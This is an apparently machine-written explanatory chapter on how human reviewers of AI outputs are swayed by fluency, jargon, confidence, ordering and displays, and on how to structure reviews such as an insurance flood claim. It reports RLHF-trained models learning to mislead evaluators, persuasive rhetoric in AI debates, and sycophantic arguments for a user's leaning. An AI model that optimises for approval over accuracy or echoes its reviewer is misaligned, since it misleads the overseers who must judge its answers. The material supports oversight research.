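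## Why reviewers favour the most fluent answer

A reviewer who never sees the vote count will still see that some outputs are better written than others. In the flood claim, model A might output 150 polished words that call the exclusion "unambiguous", while model C outputs two clumsy sentences that begin "I think". The claims handler may well find A more convincing, even if C's answer is the one that fits the policy. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat fluency, or ease of reading, as a sign of truth.

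### Ease of reading as a cue to truth

Reber and Schwarz demonstrated the effect with coloured text in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, and the rest were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the clearer statements true more often. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, they accepted the faint statements at about the rate expected by chance and the clear ones above that rate, whether or not the statements were true.

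Making a statement easier to read had only a small effect on whether people believed it, about 0.13 standard deviations, and the effect may not be reliable. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, averaging about 0.49 standard deviations across earlier studies. When three AI outputs make the same claim, a reviewer reads it three times, which could make them more likely to believe it.

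Style can affect how accurate a text seems even when legibility is the same. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, lists an experiment in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than unrhymed ones. But differences in colour or rhyme are not much like the differences between two AI outputs, so experiments with written explanations are a better guide for reviewers.

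Relying on fluency made more sense when good prose took effort. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that articulate writing used to require education and careful editing, so it was some evidence of competence. Suppose half the letters an insurer receives about disputed claims come from people who know the subject. If 90% of their letters are well written, compared with 30% of the others, a well-written letter has a 75% chance of coming from someone who knows the subject. If AI tools raise both figures to 99%, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for any letter.

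Zhang and colleagues then tested whether people could distinguish true summaries of academic topics from fabricated ones of similar length and tone. Eighty-one people rated summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Without any label or other aid, they gave the fabrications an average of 6.3 and the true text 5.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison is flawed because the fabrications were about silk and matcha while the true text was about quantum computing, which people may find harder to believe. The study also excluded people with expertise in the topics, so a claims handler who knows insurance policies might do better.

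### Length and detail

In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were right. The researchers varied the explanation that accompanied the answer. For GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

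People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. Longer explanations made them readier to accept answers without improving their discrimination, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

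The longer explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of detail. The distinction matters because a reviewer can check details. If A's output gives the depth of the water and the time of the burst, the handler can compare both with the repair log. An unchecked precise figure may be no more reliable than a vague one.

A small experiment with a newer model had mixed results. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers had planted errors in the conclusions of seven. The table shows the study's statistical estimates of how often people judged an answer correctly.

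| Length of answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71% | 25% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% |
| Long | 80% | 31% |

Reviewers seem to catch errors best in medium-length answers, but the estimates are very uncertain. The 54% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 71%. With only seven wrong answers divided among three lengths, one or two unusually easy questions could explain much of the difference. The study is a reason to doubt that shorter answers are always safer, but it doesn't establish an ideal length.

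### Jargon

Technical language can make an empty explanation seem complete. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one example, the circular explanation for why some sweets give off light when crushed was only that crushing them can produce light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide", which gave most readers no information they could use. People found circular explanations more satisfying with jargon, although it never made them easier to understand and sometimes made them harder.

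Adding jargon to an explanation that already covered every step from cause to effect didn't make it more satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made it less satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" also made circular explanations more satisfying, so the effect can't depend on people understanding the words.

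Many insurance terms could work this way. An output might state that the exclusion applies because the event was "a fortuitous inundation within the excluded peril". This means that the exclusion applies because the event was a flood, which is the point in dispute. Reviewers can test such a sentence by restating it in ordinary words and checking whether it still gives a reason.

### Confident wording

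Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. People trusted an answer much more when it began "I am sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". This is sensible if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of that information. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60.

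The researchers then used existing ratings to simulate what would happen if an answer's wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two already matched, such as those for low-confidence answers that began "I am not sure". In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants did not use a system that adjusted its wording.

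People's own answers didn't improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A reviewer with several outputs has other answers to consider, so knowing which one to doubt might be more useful, but the experiment didn't test this.

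The effect of confident wording also varies by language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited people bilingual in English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a difficult geography question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Separately, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strongly confident wording on a broad multiple-choice test.

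| Language | People relied on confident wording | GPT-4o was wrong when confident | Estimated reliance on confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so it estimates risk rather than counting actual mistakes. It also combines reliance measured on geography questions with errors on a different test. The clearest finding is that GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual speakers were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. A team that translates outputs for its reviewers therefore can't assume that "I think" will make them equally cautious in each language.

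Removing expressions of confidence might not help either. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones. If an editor deletes "I think" from C's output to make it match the others, the handler may read the result as certain.

### How training can reward persuasion

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. If raters favour convincing answers, this training can make the model more convincing without making it more accurate.

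Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. If its accuracy rises to 60%, its approval rate rises to 64%. If its accuracy stays at 50% but raters approve 50% of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 65%. Training based only on approval would reward the second change slightly more.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this pattern in two small models, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote computer programs. Training increased human approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were right. The programs were evaluated by students who had experience in the programming language and ten minutes to test each program. Their error rate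 rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

The trained model's programs were less readable than before, but they passed the simple tests people usually run and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for, so fluent writing alone doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues had no reward model for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. That reward matched how the students judged programs, but it was a much cruder signal than a developer might use, so the size of the increase may not apply to current models.

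Two later papers discuss related effects of training, but neither tests them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liang and others as evidence that RLHF can encourage plausible statements and misleading uses of true facts. Rathi and colleagues mention the hypothesis that preference training contributes to overconfident wording, because people prefer answers that sound certain.

A panel of models gives limited protection against this problem. If developers train the models on similar human preferences, they could all learn to present weak answers persuasively. The reviewer would then see several well-written arguments for the same error.

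### Persuasive rhetoric in a debate

One possible safeguard is to let another model challenge a persuasive answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style still influences people when both sides can respond. Each of their 369 participants read one debate between two AI models about a detective puzzle, then chose which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, the researchers altered one side's rhetoric to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

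Verdicts moved towards the side with the altered rhetoric by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), which is roughly the change from a neutral debate. A side's chances of winning were about 17 points higher when it had the altered rhetoric than when its opponent did, twice the change from neutral.

There were four kinds of alteration: an early framing that might anchor the reader's judgment, logical fallacies, jargon and extra length. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. Each estimate was based on only a fraction of the participants, so the experiment can't show which techniques worked or whether some were stronger than others.

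The overall effect may also be larger than in everyday use. Before the experiment, the researchers tested each altered debate on six model judges. They kept it only if it moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it, so the human participants saw rhetoric already selected for its influence on models. The researchers had also told the debaters to use these techniques, so the result doesn't show how often models would use them without being told to.

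Noticing the rhetoric may have helped. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. This is also only a correlation, but it suggests that reviewers may do better when they focus on evidence that bears directly on the answer.

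The order of speakers also appeared to matter. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each story always used the same order, so some of this difference could come from two stories being easier than the other two.

### When good writing is a fair guide

A preference for fluent answers isn't always harmful, because the best writer on a panel may also be the most accurate model. Suppose model A is 70% accurate, model C is 80% accurate and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 38% of yes-or-no questions. A handler who always chooses the better-written output will be right in 63% of those disagreements if C writes better, but in only 37% if A does, which is worse than tossing a coin. A team with labelled cases can check whether the preference helps by having someone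 pick the best-written output in each past disagreement and counting how often it was right.

Confident wording can also be some indication of accuracy. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong expressions of confidence, although the two Llama models showed no such difference.

A preference for readable text did no obvious harm in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026). Researchers edited abstracts to get them accepted at an imaginary conference. When they didn't know who had written the originals, they changed AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, often because they found the AI's text more readable. Reviewers' decisions didn't depend on whether the original came from an AI or a person. However, reviewers were judging whether an abstract seemed good enough, and their acceptance doesn't establish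 that its claims are accurate.

People also sometimes reject an AI's judgment because it is confident. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. Participants also saw predictions from a fictitious AI lie detector, each with a confidence score. They followed a detector with 89% accuracy more than one with 54%. But the more confident a prediction was, the further they departed from it, especially when the prediction was that someone was lying. Their changes either made the detector's results worse or had no benefit.

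The scale could explain some of that pattern, because people who gave moderate answers throughout would automatically be further from the most confident predictions. The researchers offer two other explanations: people overestimated their own ability to detect lies, and accusing someone has negative social consequences. The experiment used numbers, so it provides little evidence about confident prose. But it does suggest that a claims handler might resist an output that accuses the owner of inventing the damage, however certain it sounds.

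### Reducing the influence of style

Some remedies have support from experiments, and others are reasonable precautions that follow from the evidence above.

| Remedy | Support |
|---|---|
| Ask reviewers a follow-up question or have them write their own explanation | Tested: made empty explanations with jargon less appealing |
| Match the wording to the model's confidence | Simulated with existing ratings: better judgment of the AI, but no better final answers |
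| Show which claims someone has verified | Tested only with markings that were always correct |
| Put every output in a common format and length | Reasonable precaution |
| List the claims separately from the prose | Reasonable precaution |
| Test the same answer in two styles | Established experimental method, reasonable as a routine check |

In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, people were less impressed by circular explanations with jargon after trying to answer follow-up questions that required information found only in a complete explanation. Writing their own explanations also reduced the advantage of jargon. However, the experiments measured people's satisfaction, not the accuracy of their decisions. In the flood case, the handler could try to explain, without looking back at A's output, why water from a pipe counts as a flood.

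Warnings and training may have a narrower effect. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) taught people to associate fluency with falsehood. This was harder when the fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast, and training with colour contrast didn't carry over to repetition. A reviewer who learns to distrust jargon may therefore still favour a long answer. Distrusting all polished writing would lead the reviewer to reject good answers too.

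Matching wording to confidence requires a reliable measure of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities, which a team may not have. Asking a model how sure it is can be a poor substitute. GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence, for example, scored near chance.

A common format is simplest if the team asks for it before the models answer. Each output on the flood claim could have the same five entries:

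- the answer
- the meaning of "flood" that it uses
- the policy wording that supports this meaning
- the facts on which the answer depends
- what would change the answer

A's 150 polished words might then shrink to five entries: "applies", "water covering land that is usually dry", no policy wording, "water covered the basement floor" and "nothing". C's two clumsy sentences might include the notice that defines flood as a "general" condition. The handler could see at once that only C had cited the policy. Keeping the entries to a similar length would remove another difference between the outputs, though a strict limit could cut a necessary qualification.

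Having an AI rewrite finished outputs is riskier. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through a chain of 100 AI rewrites, with the instruction to share the important parts each time. On average, about nine of the article's 26 recorded details survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and supporting figures often disappeared. In related tests, texts with different levels of certainty ended up sounding moderately confident. People found the rewritten material more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from it.

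One rewrite should lose much less than 100 rewrites would, and the instruction to share only important parts encouraged cuts. But even one rewrite could remove the qualification a case depends on, or make a tentative answer sound as certain as the others. A team that rewrites outputs should tell the model to preserve every claim, source and hedge, and should let the reviewer open the original. Someone should also compare a sample of the rewrites with their originals.

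Separating claims from prose is a more limited change. The display can list each output's chain of steps, like those used to find the crux, before the full text, so the handler can examine each step without the surrounding rhetoric. But the list can be wrong or incomplete, and a neat list may itself look authoritative. Marking claims as verified could also help, but only if the markings are accurate, which is a question about evidence displays more than writing style.

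To find out whether its reviewers are sensitive to style, a team can run a small experiment:

1. Choose past outputs, including both right and wrong answers.
2. Prepare a polished version and a plain version of each, with the same claims and the same expressions of uncertainty.
3. Give each reviewer one version at random.
4. Compare how often reviewers accept each version, separately for right and wrong answers.

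If polish leads reviewers to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, it isn't helping them tell the two apart. Reliably detecting a rise in acceptance from 60% to 80% would take about 80 decisions per version, and a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350. Right and wrong answers each need that many decisions, so a small team may only be able to detect large effects.

The same test works for questions of interpretation, even without a reference label, though it can't show which interpretation is right. If handlers choose a broad meaning of "flood" when the argument for it is polished, but a narrow one when the same argument is written plainly, then the writing is affecting their decisions, not just the policy and the reasons.

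## When the reviewer should see the outputs

A claims handler who reads model A's polished "yes" before opening the policy may look mainly for wording that supports it. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer or number a person sees. A handler who judges the claim before reading any output avoids that anchor but may cling to their own first answer instead.

| Sequence | Likely anchor | Reviewer's time | What the record shows |
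|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs first | The first output | Usually shortest | Only the final decision |
| Own judgment first | The reviewer's first answer | Similar or slightly longer | The answer before and after the outputs |
| Outputs one at a time | The first output, or the reviewer's own answer if they record one | Longest if the reviewer notes a view after each | Which output changed the reviewer's mind |

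The record matters because RAIR and RSR both require the reviewer's first answer. If the handler sees the outputs before deciding "yes", nobody can tell later whether A persuaded them or they would have decided that anyway.

A team can combine the last two sequences, as *More Isn't Always Better* did. But that experiment had no group that saw all the advice at once, so it can't show whether revealing the advice gradually helped.

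### Making people commit or wait

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they follow an AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after recording their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The main comparison pools these three designs.

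| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Delayed suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The delays reduced overreliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that the delays also lowered people's accuracy on questions the AI got right, from 72% to about 67%.

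The three delayed designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit might come from pausing as much as from committing to an answer. People tended to give worse ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which could make such a system hard to introduce. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that measures of this kind have increased deference to automated advice in some studies.

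### Experts who kept their first answer

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affected the judgments of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its assessment from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, and those who made a provisional diagnosis first reported it 65% of the time.

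Judging first did not make the radiologists more accurate. That group was 90% accurate and the other 91%, while the AI alone scored 94%. Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. The accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements, so changing more answers would probably have helped. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image.

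The order made the most difference on findings that did not need immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw its output first and 65% if they judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The order also mattered on findings that the researchers expected radiologists to disagree about, for example because the definition was vague (73% against 64%), and made almost no difference on easier ones. The gap on hard-to-define findings suggests that anchoring could be a bigger problem when reviewers decide what counts as a "flood" than when they decide where the water came from. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labelling, also raises the concern that a reviewer may confirm an AI's label because it is plausible.

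Whether judging first improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, radiologists who judged first were four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. Given those differences, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 67% of the time. The same calculation for the meal experiment gives a threshold of 79%. Both thresholds are rough, and the differences in the X-ray study could be due to chance.

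In Kohli's panel of nine, the majority was right on 63% of split items and 91% of unanimous ones, which suggests that a reviewer's first judgment, made before seeing the outputs, is most useful when the models disagree. In random checks of unanimous cases, the purpose of a first judgment is to give the team an answer that the panel hasn't influenced.

### Tests with language models

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on language models. In the trial, 70 physicians used a customised GPT-4 to diagnose up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other wrote their answers first, then pasted them into the system along with the case.

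Physicians who saw the AI's output before giving their own answers scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. The AI alone averaged 87%, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy, though it might not be with a weaker model.

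These physicians were more willing to change their minds than the radiologists. Among those who judged first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Judging first took 688 seconds per case and consulting the AI first took 631, but the difference was not significant. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it significant.

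The trial also revealed a problem with letting the model see the reviewer's answer. Everett and colleagues later examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3% when it hadn't. The AI may therefore have partly repeated the physician's answer instead of giving an independent second opinion, which could explain some of the advantage of AI-first.

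*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a similar tendency in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. On average, the model gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. A team should therefore generate every output before the reviewer starts and should not show the models the reviewer's notes.

Reviewers who reach their own answer before seeing the AI outputs can still abandon it when it is correct. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who had diagnosed a case correctly on their own occasionally switched to an incorrect AI suggestion.

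*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a judge-first procedure for accountants who use a language model. The system hides the model's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. The paper does not test the procedure on accountants and leaves open whether it would reduce harmful reliance on the model or strengthen a mistaken first view.

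### Hiding names, votes and order

Blinding means withholding information that could bias a judgment. Each form of it also costs the reviewer something useful.

| Step | Bias it reduces | Information it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the models' names | Deference to a well-known or favourite model | Each model's track record |
| Hide the vote count until the reviewer records a judgment | The pull of the majority | How far the models agree |
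| Randomise the order of the outputs | A regular advantage for whichever model comes first | A helpful order, such as the most accurate model first |

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that a source's reputation matters. In 83,265 Scottish screening cases, the second person to read a mammogram could look up the first reader's identity and opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The study found no link between agreement and cancer detection, and deferring to an experienced colleague can be sensible.

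Hiding the source can also make reviewers less alert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check mammogram readings by either an AI or a colleague, and randomly chose when to reveal the source. The radiologists corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. They also had information about the AI's accuracy, so knowing the source helped them judge how much to trust a reading.

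A reasonable compromise is to replace each model's name with its track record, such as "right on 18 of 20 similar questions", and to show that record after the first judgment. Without it, the handler couldn't weight the votes by accuracy. Putting the outputs in a common format also makes it harder to recognise a model by its style.

Hiding the vote count works only until the handler has read the outputs and can count the votes. The handler therefore needs to record a judgment before opening the first output. After that, the count is useful evidence on factual questions, especially alongside the panel's past accuracy.

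Randomising the order of the outputs stops anchoring from favouring the same model every time, although it doesn't prevent anchoring in any one case. If the system stores the order, the team can also measure the effect by comparing how often reviewers adopt a model's answer when it appears first and when it appears last.

### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening is a large-scale precedent. In the UK and many other European countries, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides, which is called arbitration.

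A second independent reading finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* is a Dutch study of 99,013 screenings. Adding a second reader who couldn't see the first reader's decision raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and led to 530 more recalls of women who did not have cancer.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the effect of hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader, using data from 1.1 million women screened in England. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. Seeing the decision therefore increased agreement, and some cases that might have gone to arbitration never did.

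Blinding was associated with slightly fewer recalls after arbitration (3.96% against 4.16%) and a similar rate of cancer detection. But the study did not assign blinding at random. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although first readers never had an earlier decision to see. At least some of the difference in recalls may therefore come from differences between screening centres.

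Arbitration helps when readers disagree, but it can't correct errors they share. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a Norwegian study, 23% of the cancers found at screening came from cases where the two readers had disagreed. Another 911 cancers appeared between screenings, and both readers had cleared 81% of those women, though some of these cancers may not have been visible at the time.

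More recent studies replace one reader with an AI. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) reran the process on past mammograms, with pairs of human readers arbitrating. The result was no worse than with two human readers, within the study's 5% margin. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but estimated reading time fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar pattern, with 60% more arbitration readings and 32% less reader time.

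The arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study also overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly recalled. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had some reason to doubt it.

For AI panels, the screening evidence supports running the models separately, without showing any model another's answer. It offers less guidance about the reviewer, because blinding in screening applies to the second reader. A claims handler resolving a split panel is more like the arbitrator, who sees both earlier opinions in the Scottish service. None of these studies tested whether arbitrators should judge a case before seeing those opinions. The comparison is also limited because biopsies can show which screening reader was right, while no equivalent test exists for the meaning of "flood".

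### A sequence for the flood claim

The handler could work through the burst main claim as follows, after the three models have answered separately. The times are assumptions, not measurements.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the policy and the repair log, without the outputs | 6 |
| Record an answer, the meaning of "flood" behind it, the supporting wording and a confidence level | 2 |
| Read the three outputs in random order, without names, and note after each whether the answer has changed | 6 |
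| See the vote count and any track record on factual questions | 1 |
| Decide and write the reasons, including a reply to the best opposing argument | 5 |
| Total | 20 |

The reply to the opposing argument is a precaution against clinging to the first answer, though none of these experiments tested it.

Starting with the outputs would take about 15 minutes, because the handler would skip the first judgment, the notes between outputs and the separate look at the votes. Those steps add five minutes, which makes the review a third longer. The difference in the physicians' trial was smaller, at 9%, but nobody in that trial had to make notes after each of several outputs.

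With the shared answers in the earlier example, 288 of 1,000 claims go to the handler. Adding 100 random checks of unanimous cases brings the total to 388 claims and about 129 hours. The extra steps account for 32 of those hours. If a 20-minute review costs $50, those steps cost $12.50 per claim. For a $75,000 basement claim, they would cover their cost if they prevented one wrong decision in 6,000.

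The first claim under a new policy wording may justify having two people read it as well. Two handlers would each complete the sequence without seeing the other's notes, and if they disagreed, a third would decide. If each person took 20 minutes and the first two disagreed on one claim in five, this would average 44 minutes per claim.

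## Which evidence and arguments help the reviewer

A reviewer can receive a model's answer alone or with a confidence score, an explanation, the model's reasoning, its sources or an argument against the answer. Each addition can lead reviewers to accept more answers, to better distinguish right answers from wrong ones (discrimination), or both. A simple measure of discrimination is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. If claims handlers accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the gap is 20 points. An addition that raises both figures by 10 points leaves that gap unchanged.

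### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, has the most detailed comparison of displays. It studied how people and an AI could best check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the reference.

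The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, assessed each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. The AI's "confidence" was the share of those remaining runs that gave the majority verdict, so low confidence meant that runs of the same model disagreed.

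The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. People recruited online, working without help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority vote on those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

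The researchers then gave people the AI's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. On the 280 difficult sentences, the AI alone was right on about 169, unaided people on about 200, and people given the search results and quotations on about 237.

The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result. Some of the people who saw the quotations had also practised in earlier rounds, so the quotations may not explain the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that the system never sent to a person.

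### Which parts of the AI's work helped

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of the AI's output were useful by giving nine groups different selections from it and a tenth group no help. Each group had about 72 people. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for the main selections.

| What people saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
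| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | No clear change | Higher | About 53% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 43% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | No clear change | 84% | About 46% |
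| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The figures marked "about" are converted from the study's regression results. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for unaided people, but the breakdown and the statistical tests match 67.3%.

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but caused many more errors when it was wrong.

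When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who is wrong when the AI is wrong has given the same answer as the AI. Unaided people matched the AI's verdict in this sense on 71% of the sentences it got right and 38% of those it got wrong, a gap of 33 points. Quotations widened the gap to 43 points, but adding the reasoning and verdict narrowed it to about 29.

The researchers offered some people double pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. This did not significantly raise accuracy, whether or not people had help, and those who saw the reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much.

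The benefit of the quotations also faded with practice. In a later round, unaided people's accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and a display with the verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than no help. Routing by confidence still worked, with 90.3% overall accuracy. A team that finds a useful display should therefore test it again once its reviewers have gained experience.

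The results apply most directly to split panels, because the AI's runs disagreed on all 280 sentences. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller displays did better than quotations alone. A verdict is most likely to mislead reviewers on cases sent to them because the AI's runs disagree.

### Explanations and reasoning traces

Many models explain their answers without being asked. Some also display a reasoning trace, the text a model generates before it answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested both on high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an argument but probably not enough to solve the problems. Participants, in groups of 25, judged an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were right.

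| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

In the paper's results, explanations written after the fact raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Traces raised acceptance only of right answers, and people who saw them were as accurate overall (60.4%) as people who saw arguments for and against. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

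Reviewers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. However, each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points, such as the fall from 54.2% to 46.9%, could be due to chance.

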